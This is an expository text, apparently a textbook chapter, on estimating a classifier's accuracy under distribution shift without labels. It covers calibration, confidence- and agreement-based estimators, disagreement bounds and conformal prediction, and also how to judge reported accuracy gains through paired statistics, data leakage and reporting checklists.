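Better training reduces the loss of accuracy under shift but doesn't remove it, so someone still has to decide whether to trust a trained classifier on data from a new source. A hospital considering a tumour classifier may have thousands of slides but no labels for them. If a pathologist labelled 400 slides chosen at random and the classifier got 90% of them right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Labelling a random sample is often the best way to estimate accuracy, but expert time is expensive, and in some uses the true label isn't known for years, if ever.

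Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs. Any such estimate needs an assumption about the shift, just as a guarantee does. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the available data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target distribution only if they also determine the correct P(y | x) there.

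For example, when half the people tested are ill, the earlier medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is right 85% of the time, and 55% of its results are positive. At a new clinic, only 23.5% of results are positive, which could mean that accuracy has fallen or risen, depending on the type of shift. If this is label shift, 5% of the clinic's patients are ill and accuracy has fallen to 80.5%. If it is covariate shift, with the test result as the input, a positive result is still right 82% of the time and a negative one 89%, so accuracy has risen to 87%.

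### Calibration before and after a shift

Most estimators use the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so a hospital could estimate accuracy from unlabelled slides by averaging the classifier's confidence on them.

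Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this ideal. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. If one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the only other bin holds 400 with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

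Developers can reduce this error without retraining the classifier. *CalArena* (2026) defines post-hoc calibration as learning a correction to a frozen classifier's probabilities from held-out labelled examples. The most common version, temperature scaling, divides all class scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by a number above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence without changing the predicted class.

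A confidence correction learned on one distribution may not suit another. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on ordinary test images and mild distortions, but ECE rose considerably as the distortions got stronger. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

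Newer models are better calibrated, but the problem remains. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that post-hoc calibration helped current models on familiar data and mild corruptions, but under severe shift it could make their calibration worse. Even then, their ECE after calibration was lower than that of older models. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected ImageNet classifiers had an ECE above 55% on sketches of the same classes. The paper's own method often reduced this to below 15%, still too large for a hospital that needs to know accuracy to within a few points.

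The choice of training loss seems to matter little for calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that no loss designed for calibration consistently beat the standard one once post-hoc calibration was applied to both. Including images that belong to none of the classes when fitting the post-hoc method improved calibration under shift.

### Estimates from confidence

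**Average confidence** estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence on the new inputs. The estimate is correct only if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out on those inputs.

**Difference of confidences** needs a weaker assumption than average confidence does, that the classifier is equally overconfident on the source and the target. Suppose it has 92% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the source, and 88% average confidence on the target. The method subtracts the seven-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy and predicts 85% accuracy on the target, whereas average confidence alone would predict 88%. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the loss of accuracy from this difference, using only synthetic shifts. On natural shifts of ImageNet, it reduced the prediction error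 by nearly half compared with other methods. Assuming no change in accuracy would have given an average error of 23 points.

**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts low-confidence predictions instead of averaging confidence. If the classifier's source error is 8%, the developer sets a threshold so that 8% of held-out source examples have a confidence below it. If 21% of target inputs then fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 79%. The prediction is correct if the number of target inputs below the threshold matches the number of target errors, as it does in the source, even if they aren't the same inputs.

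Garg and colleagues compared the three methods after temperature scaling. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC results in the table use entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, instead of the highest probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
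| ImageNet to natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 17 classes of living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC's estimates were the most accurate in every row, but their error nearly tripled when the test images showed subtypes absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a broad class. A hospital can't tell from its unlabelled slides which row its situation resembles.

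### Estimates from agreement

The rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows a line much like the one for accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept, which gives a simple procedure:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on source data and on target data.
2. Put the agreement rates on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. If the points lie close to the line, apply it to each network's source accuracy.

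For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.20, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on the rebuilt test set. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

If agreement fits a line poorly, that also warns that accuracy may not follow one. On the tumour slides, neither followed a line (R² of 0.23 for agreement), and a refined version of the method was wrong by 5.5 points on average, against 11.9 for ATC. On most of the datasets where both followed a line, its error was about two points or less. It also worked with networks saved at different stages of a single training run, so a developer doesn't have to train dozens of models.

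The slopes and intercepts for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks. For logistic regression, random forests and kernel SVMs, agreement could still follow a line, but a different one from accuracy. Developers who have fitted several simple read-outs to one set of features therefore can't assume the procedure will work.

### A bound from disagreement

An estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic in a particular case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead look for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic is linear and uses the first network's features or its class scores. With probability at least 1 − δ,

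target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. If the source error is 5% and the critic disagrees on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, the first two terms add up to 27%. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so accuracy should be at least 69.6%.

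The bound assumes that the classifier's error rises no more from source to target under the true labels than under the critic's labels. It is much less pessimistic than the bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, which covers every pair of classifiers, and it can stay informative even if the two domains are easy to tell apart.

The table shows results across eleven image datasets, for networks trained without aligning the features of the two domains adversarially:

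| Method | True error within the prediction | Average distance from true error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% of cases | 10.6 points |
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 points |
| Bound, critic on class scores | 99% | 15.0 points |
| Bound, critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 points |

ATC was too optimistic in 70% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimator would be too optimistic in about half. The bound was rarely too optimistic, but it often predicted a much larger error than the true one. When features were adversarially aligned and the critic used class scores, the bound held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because this alignment removes the differences between domains that let a critic disagree.

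The critic may also fail to find the largest disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, a critic can minimise its training loss without disagreeing as much as possible. The bound is then too low. Training with their own loss produced more disagreement than the original loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But when they repeated the original experiments with small δ, the setting a cautious hospital would choose, both versions of the bound failed more often than δ allows.

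### A benchmark of the estimators

Papers that introduce estimators have tested them mostly on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models in *ODP-Bench*. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between an estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies, where −1 means the estimator ranked the models in reverse order.

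The best four methods overall were ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often the predicted class stays the same after a slight change to the input. COTT compares the predictions on new data with the distribution of labels in the source data.

| Test data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
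| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tumour slides | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| Blond hair, worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The high values at the top are less useful than they look. On ImageNetV2, a developer could order the models almost perfectly by their ImageNet accuracy, because accuracy on the two datasets is almost linearly related. A correct order also doesn't show how accurate any of the models is, so it doesn't help a hospital that has only one candidate model.

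The last three rows show results for each model when it is tested only on a group that contradicts a spurious correlation, such as blond men when most of the blond people in training were women. None of the four leading methods reached 0.5 in any of these rows, and several ranked the models in nearly the reverse order. When Yu and colleagues tested each class of the PACS pictures separately, where no strong spurious correlation was involved, the methods they tried mostly worked well, so small or unusual subgroups aren't enough to cause these failures.

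### Why shortcuts don't lower confidence

Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers are overconfident about these groups. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence, because his picture contains a cue that was reliable in training.

In the earlier two-feature example, the core feature is right 80% of the time in training and the spurious one 95%. The rule that does best in training is perfectly calibrated on the source, with 98.7% confidence when the two features point to the same class and 82.6% when they don't.

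| How often the spurious feature is right | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 86% |

Accuracy falls by 90 points and confidence by only nine, because the features conflict more often after the reversal. A classifier that ignored the core feature would be 95% confident about every input in all three rows. Comparing several models wouldn't help either if they had all learned the same shortcut, since their predictions would still agree.

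Confidence-based estimates can still work for some spurious correlations. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a problem where the core feature is a number spread uniformly within each class. Only exceptions to the spurious correlation are misclassified or fall below the threshold. If 30% of the exceptions are misclassified, 30% of them also fall below the threshold, so the two counts rise equally as exceptions become more common. This no longer holds if the core feature's range changes. For example, if the range narrows towards the boundary in the target data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

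A disagreement bound can sometimes show that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the critic looks for another rule that fits the source. Suppose the classifier uses only the spurious feature and the core feature is always right. A critic that uses the core feature disagrees with the classifier on 5% of source inputs and 95% of inputs after the reversal. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is the 5% source error plus the 90-point rise in disagreement, or 95%, which equals the true error. But if the core feature is right only 80% of the time, as in the table, the critic disagrees on 23% of source inputs and 77% after the reversal. The bound is then 5 + 54 = 59%, although the true error is still 95%.

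Features that stay the same under a shift can also hide a growing calibration error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 15 feature extractors on satellite images with and without added cloud. The less the features changed when cloud was added, the more the calibration error tended to grow (a rank correlation of 0.52). Fifteen extractors are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result makes sense, since a read-out can't become less confident in response to a change that doesn't affect its input features.

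### Testing for an acceptable loss

A hospital may not need to know the exact accuracy, only whether it is much worse than the developer's figure. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this into a hypothesis test with a margin m, the largest loss that the user would accept:

1. On labelled source data, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier is right from twelve signals, such as its confidence and the gap between its top two class scores.
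2. Apply this regression to the developer's test data and to the user's unlabelled data, which gives each input an estimated probability of being classified correctly.
3. Start from the hypothesis that the user's average is more than m below the test average.
4. Return "suitable" if the data reject that hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Suppose the estimated averages are 90% on 2,000 test inputs and 89% on 2,000 user inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each set, and m is three points. The user's average is two points above the 87% limit, and the standard error is 0.63 points, so the test returns "suitable". With only 100 user inputs, the standard error is 2.05 points, and the result is inconclusive with the same averages. The test returns "suitable" only when there is enough evidence that the user's average is above the limit, which is the right requirement for a hospital.

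The test limits false approvals to a chosen rate, usually 5%, but only if the regression's average error is known on both the test data and the user's data. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring this error on a small labelled sample from the user and adjusting the margin. If the regression's estimate is two points too high on the user's data and correct on the test data, the margin shrinks from three points to one, and the first result above becomes inconclusive. However, a sample of 400 labelled slides would give the error only to within about three points, as large as the original margin.

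They tested the filter without this adjustment and with a margin of zero. On satellite images from new years and regions, it approved the classifier in 1.8% of the cases where it should not have. It never approved the classifier when accuracy was more than three points below the test accuracy, and usually did when accuracy was more than three points above. The almost 29,000 comparisons reuse just 46 sets of user images and three networks, so they cover far fewer than 29,000 different shifts. The filter is designed only for covariate shift and average accuracy. Since all of its signals come from the classifier's outputs, a shortcut can cause it to fail in the same way as the other estimators.

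### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Another kind of tool tries to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes the basic design, in which the tool calculates a confidence score for each input and treats the input as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold.

Researchers usually score these detectors on how well they separate two datasets. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) tested whether a network trained on photographs of house numbers could tell them from small photographs of everyday objects. Using the highest class probability gave an AUROC of 97.4%, and the paper's method gave 99.2%. Any answer the network gave for a photograph of an object would be wrong, so detecting the photograph was the same as detecting an error. Slides from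 a new hospital belong to the same classes as before, so the network may still classify them correctly, and detecting that a slide is new doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

A classifier can be accurate on inputs that look unfamiliar. The pathology features described earlier identify a slide's hospital with more than 90% accuracy, so a good detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag nearly every slide from a new hospital, even if the classifier were as accurate there as anywhere else. The classifier can also make mistakes on inputs that look familiar, such as a photo of a waterbird on land. Waterbirds and land backgrounds are both common in the training data, but they rarely appear together.

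Guillory and colleagues tested whether the distance between two datasets predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses from one to the other. They tried several standard distances between features, including one based on how well a domain classifier can tell the datasets apart. These distances predicted losses on synthetic shifts reasonably well, but on natural shifts they did worse than averaging the classifier's confidence. A large distance shows that the data has changed, which is a good reason to label some examples, but it doesn't show how many predictions are wrong.

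A classifier's confidence also doesn't always drop when inputs are completely unlike the training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, and most of the methods they compared still gave high-confidence predictions.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that nobody can measure the uncertainty due to a shift without labelled target data, but one can calculate how far the learned distribution could move before an individual prediction changes. One of their measures combines confidence with familiarity by using the difference between the joint probabilities P(x, y) of the two most likely classes. If two patients both have a 90% probability of being ill, but one has a combination of symptoms that is 100 times rarer, that patient's difference is 100 times smaller and the prediction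 counts as less robust. On 14 small tabular datasets, such measures could beat standard uncertainty measures at picking out likely errors, with and without shift, and combining the two could do better still. The experiments used only two kinds of classifier, both of which model the inputs as well as the labels.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version works as follows:

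1. For each of n held-out labelled examples, calculate the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
2. Sort the scores and find the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 examples, this is the 900th smallest.
3. For a new input, include every class whose own score is no higher than that value.

The set then contains the correct class at least 90% of the time on average, however badly calibrated the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The proof assumes only that the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores.

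A distribution shift breaks that assumption. The procedure still returns sets, but the 90% guarantee no longer applies, and the sets may not get larger to indicate this. In the two-feature example, every set contains only the predicted class before and after the reversal. That class is correct 95% of the time in training but 5% of the time after the reversal.

The guarantee can still partly hold if the developer knows what kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, weighting the held-out scores by P_T(x) / P_S(x) restores the 90% rate if the weights are correct and the source covers the target. If a few of the weights are very large, the sets may grow to include every class. Under label shift, the developer can choose a separate cut-off for each class. At least 90% of ill patients then get a set that includes "ill", and at least 90% of healthy patients get one that includes "healthy",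 whatever the prevalence. The unlabelled results from the clinic at the start of this section fit both kinds of shift, so the developer couldn't tell from them which correction to use.

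## What does a reported accuracy gain show about reliability?

Most people who read about a classifier have only the scores in a paper, and no data, labelled or unlabelled, from the new source. Suppose a paper reports that replacing a network's last layer with a support vector machine (SVM) raises accuracy from 96.0% to 97.2% on 500 test images. The original layer classified 480 images correctly and the SVM classified 486, so the claim depends on a net difference of six images.

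This claim is invented, but the size of the gain is typical. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 126 classification papers from a leading medical imaging conference. The median test set had 500 images, and the median difference in accuracy was about one percentage point.

### Is the gain larger than chance would produce?

The standard errors of the two scores are 0.88 and 0.74 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.88² + 0.74²), or about 1.15 points, so the gain is about one standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 3.5 points.

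That calculation would suit two classifiers tested on separate sets of 500 images. Here both classified the same images, using the same features, so they probably failed on many of the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which compares the two models item by item. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If b images are right only with the SVM and c only with the original read-out, the standard error of the gain is

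√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The two scores show that b − c is 6 but don't determine b + c. The last column below gives the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the two read-outs were equally accurate and each disagreement were a coin toss.

| Right only with the SVM | Right only with the original | Standard error of the gain | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.49 points | 3% |
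| 10 | 4 | 0.75 points | 18% |
| 20 | 14 | 1.17 points | 39% |

So the same pair of scores can be fairly good evidence or almost none, and a reader can't tell which without knowing b and c. In the last row the classifiers share no errors, and pairing gives no advantage.

Only 13% of the classification papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined tested for statistical significance. The team had no image-by-image results, so it estimated from other datasets how often two models are right on the same image. Using this estimate, the team calculated that in 86% of the papers, the probability that the winning method was no better than the runner-up was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%. The reliance on other datasets is a weakness, although the conclusion held when the team tried higher and lower estimates. The team also calculated that a test set would need at least eight times the median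 number of images, or about 4,000, to support a gain of one point.

### Patients, seeds and repeated attempts

Even the first row of the table assumes that the 500 images are independent. Medical test sets often contain several images per patient, and errors on these tend to go together, as they did on the tumour slides. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the differences within each cluster before squaring them:

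(1/n) · √( Σ over patients of (sum of the patient's dᵢ − d̄)² )

Here dᵢ is 1 if only the SVM is right on image i, −1 if only the original is, and 0 otherwise. The average of dᵢ over all images, d̄, is subtracted from each dᵢ before summing. The standard error stays at about 0.5 points if the six extra correct images come from six patients, but rises to 1.2 points, as large as the gain itself, if all six show the same patient.

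The size of this correction varies a lot. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test for language models but raised it by only 10% on another. In *MalariaNet* (2026), Hou, He and colleagues classified blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Treating the cells as independent gave a 95% interval of ±0.6 points, while resampling whole slides gave ±1.2 points for two training runs and ±3.3 for a third. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026), however, resampling whole hospital admissions instead of single patient-days hardly changed the intervals.

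None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Fitting an SVM to fixed features gives practically the same boundary every time, but retraining the network with another random seed gives different features. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports that a model that looks better with one seed can look significantly worse with another. The invented paper should therefore compare the two read-outs on the features from each of several training runs.

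The choice of test data can affect measured accuracy more than the random seed does. In *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026), a study of virus-infected cells, accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 93.9% depending on which row of wells the researchers held out, while changing the seed moved it by only about 0.4 points. The new model still beat the baseline by 2.9 to 5.0 points on all three held-out rows, which is much better evidence of an improvement than a lead on one split.

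The SVM may also have been one of many read-outs the team tried. Suppose they tried ten, all as accurate as the original, and luck moved each measured gain independently with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. On average, the best of the ten would appear about 1.15 points better than the original, which is nearly the whole reported gain. Read-outs on the same features make similar errors, so picking the best would inflate the gain by less than this, but not by zero.

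Researchers can correct for this if they count every comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to all pairs of models, not just those a user might want to report. Holm's method, one of its options, would compare the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10 = 0.005, so even the result in the first row of the table, with a p-value of 0.03, would not be significant.

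It is simpler to choose the read-out on a validation set and use the test set once. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, allows the use of test data to calculate the final scores but never to change the system. The validation data matter too, since DomainBed's comparisons showed that the rule for choosing settings could affect accuracy more than the training method did.

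### Was the test clean?

A gain can be statistically solid and still come from a faulty test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define data leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and label that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It usually inflates the score, because the relationship doesn't exist in the population that the claim is about. They divide leakage into three main types:

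- The training and test data are not cleanly separated. A team may have no test set at all, leave duplicate images on both sides, or use the whole dataset to select features or fill in missing values. In the SVM pipeline, computing the scaling constants or the principal components from all the images before splitting them would count.
- The model uses an input that it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. The antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model raise the same problem.
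- The test set doesn't come from the population of interest. It may contain the same patients as the training set, or data from before the training period when the task is to predict the future. It may also leave out hard cases, as when a study of autism excluded the borderline ones.

The third type of leakage overlaps with distribution shift. A score from one hospital is a legitimate estimate for that hospital, and it counts as this type of leakage only when the paper makes a claim about other hospitals.

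Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 30 fields and 648 papers. These totals don't give the share of all papers with leakage, because the reviewers chose their papers in different ways and many fields have had no review. They are probably too low for the papers covered, since most reviewers read the text but not the code.

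Kapoor and Narayanan's case study suggests that leakage can favour one classifier over another even when both are evaluated on the same faulty test. They checked 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their code and data, and found leakage in four. These were the only four that claimed complex models, such as random forests, were better than logistic regression. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leakage had affected the simple models too, but the complex ones were better able to exploit it. An SVM with a flexible boundary could gain an advantage over a linear last layer for the same reason.

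### How the choice of split changes the result

The malaria study by Hou and colleagues resembles the invented claim because one of its experiments replaced only the final classifier. Its main dataset contains 27,558 images of single blood cells, half of them infected. Earlier researchers had nearly always split these images at random, so cells from the same slide, with the same stain and lighting, appeared in both the training and test data. Hou and colleagues compared a random split with one that kept all the cells from each slide in the same set.

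Accuracy fell from 97.1% with the random split to 95.6% with the split by slide. This drop is similar to the variation between seeds, but all eight networks tested lost accuracy, by 0.25 to 1.45 points. The eight results aren't independent, since they come from the same slides.

The effect on the comparison was larger. The alternative classifier, which used the angle between a cell's features and a learned prototype of each class, seemed to help on images from another laboratory showing a different species of parasite:

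| How the team split the training source | Original classifier, other laboratory | Replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 63.8% | 70.8% | 7.0 |
| Whole slides | 53.2% | 55.0% | 1.8 |

An early version of the paper presented the seven-point gain as a contribution. When whole slides were kept together, the gain was well within the seed-to-seed variation of about 5.5 points and changed sign between seeds. Hou and colleagues call the original gain an artefact of leakage. That may be too strong, because three seeds with so much variation can't rule out a real gain of several points. But neither experiment gives a good reason to prefer the new classifier.

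Leakage, here caused by putting images of the same person in both the training and test sets, can produce a high score even when the labels are meaningless. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, researchers gave the people in a dataset random labels. Networks reached 95% accuracy when slices of the same brain could appear in both sets, and 50% when each person's slices stayed together, so the networks must have recognised the people. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient.

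Splitting by patient removes this problem but still mixes old and new data. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance from hospital records, compared random splits with chronological ones in 21 matched analyses. Training on earlier data and testing on later data lowered the AUROC by 0.04 on average.

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on where people will use the classifier. *Model validation in machine learning* notes that putting data from the same sites in both sets can be appropriate if the classifier will serve the same mixture of those sites. If it will serve a new hospital, the test should hold out whole hospitals.

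### What would the gain mean at another hospital?

If the SVM's gain is real and the test was clean, the gain to expect at a second hospital depends on how accuracy there relates to accuracy at the first. Suppose that for earlier models, probit-scaled accuracy at the second hospital was 0.7 times that at the first. This trend predicts that the original read-out would score 89.0% at the second hospital and the SVM 91.0%, so a gain of 1.2 points at the first hospital would become 2 points at the second.

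If the SVM scores 91.0% there, it has only moved along the known trend. If it scores 93%, it has two points of effective robustness, which is some evidence that it handles the shift better. If it scores 89% or less, the gain hasn't carried over to the shifted data. Telling these outcomes apart takes a fair amount of labelled data, because a score of 91% on 500 images has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

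For some shifts, such as the one between hospitals in the WILDS tumour slides, there is no trend that lets a reader predict accuracy on new data from accuracy on the original data. When Teney and colleagues changed only the read-out on these slides, as the invented paper does, higher accuracy at the old hospitals often came with lower accuracy at the new one. A reader who knows only that the SVM scored higher on the original data can't tell whether it would score higher or lower on shifted data.

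The gain can also hide a loss within the original test set. Suppose 450 of the 500 images come from scanner A and 50 from scanner B:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original read-out | 435 of 450 (96.7%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 96.0% |
| SVM | 444 of 450 (98.7%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 97.2% |

The average rises by 1.2 points while accuracy on scanner B falls by six. If these rates held at a hospital that used the two scanners equally, the original would score 93.3% and the SVM 91.3%. The drop on scanner B is only three images and could easily be chance, so a paper needs enough examples from each subgroup as well as a separate score for each. Subgroups can be scored separately only if somebody has recorded them. Salaudeen and colleagues had to search image by image for the hidden subsets on which better models tended to do worse.

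### Do benchmark scores transfer?

Some biologists think papers in their field routinely claim too much. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) object to using a benchmark score as evidence that a model will work wherever people deploy it, because this assumes that the test data vary in much the same way as the data it will be used on. They argue that no test set can cover the practically endless combinations of distance, angle, background and other species in camera-trap photographs. They call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings.

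A clear example is a network trained on more than three million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% within its training domain but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. Among models that estimate the poses of birds in flocks, those with the highest benchmark scores weren't the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

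These cases show that a large, varied training set and a high score don't guarantee transfer, but they can't tell us how often transfer fails. The article is a short opinion piece that picks out failures, and 36% is the bottom of a range. The ImageNetV2 losses were much smaller. The article's practical advice doesn't depend on failure being common. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray ask researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want papers to link to online tools where readers can run the model on their own labelled data.

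Defenders of benchmarks point out that models tend to keep their ranking on new data. Models kept nearly the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. For a much more severe test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with unrelated classes, using images from the web and no human labelling. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order.

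*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not accuracy figures. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly judge that, for ImageNet, the evidence supports conclusions about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how accurate any of them will be on other images.

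The two sides mostly address different questions. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data, so their result is about methods. It suggests that a hospital choosing a network design to train on its own slides can learn something from ImageNet results. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are concerned with how accurate a finished model is when somebody uses it in a new place without retraining it. A stable ranking doesn't help an ecologist much if the best available model is right 36% of the time.

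The evidence on rankings also has limits. *Position* (2025) points out that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. In *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of data tables from industry, the types of model ranked differently when the researchers split the data by time instead of at random. The nine designs on ImageNet span 28 points, an average of 3.5 points between neighbours, so their stable order is little evidence that a difference of 1.2 points would hold. For the invented paper, the case for rankings gives other teams a reason to try an SVM on their own features, but it doesn't show how the paper's trained classifier would perform at their hospital.

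### What a paper has to report

Several groups have drawn up standards for reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a form with 21 questions, in which researchers argue that their test was free of each type of leakage. The form relies on honest and competent answers, which nobody can check without the code and data. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* (AI Snake Oil, 2023) presents a broader checklist that also covers other errors. Nineteen researchers contributed to its 32 recommendations, according to *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024). Not every item is required, and authors and referees decide which are relevant.

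A claim that a new read-out makes a classifier more reliable needs at least the following:

1. The number of images, patients and sites in the test set, and whether the split kept patients, sites and time periods apart.
2. The number of images that only the new read-out got right and the number that only the old one did, with an interval for the difference that allows for several images per patient.
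3. Results from several training runs, a list of all the read-outs the team tried, and the data it used to choose among them.
4. Confirmation that the team fitted every processing step on training data alone, removed duplicates, and used only inputs that will be available when the classifier makes its prediction.
5. Scores for each recorded subgroup, with the number of examples in each.
6. Scores for both read-outs on labelled data from at least one source that played no part in training or selection, without refitting either of them.
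7. A description of the places, equipment and populations to which the authors think the result applies.

The sixth item is the most expensive, and the only one that measures accuracy under shift. Without it, the invented paper could still report a more accurate classifier for new patients at the same hospital, if the other items supported that. With data from one outside hospital, the paper could also report the SVM's accuracy there. A claim about hospitals in general would need results from several.
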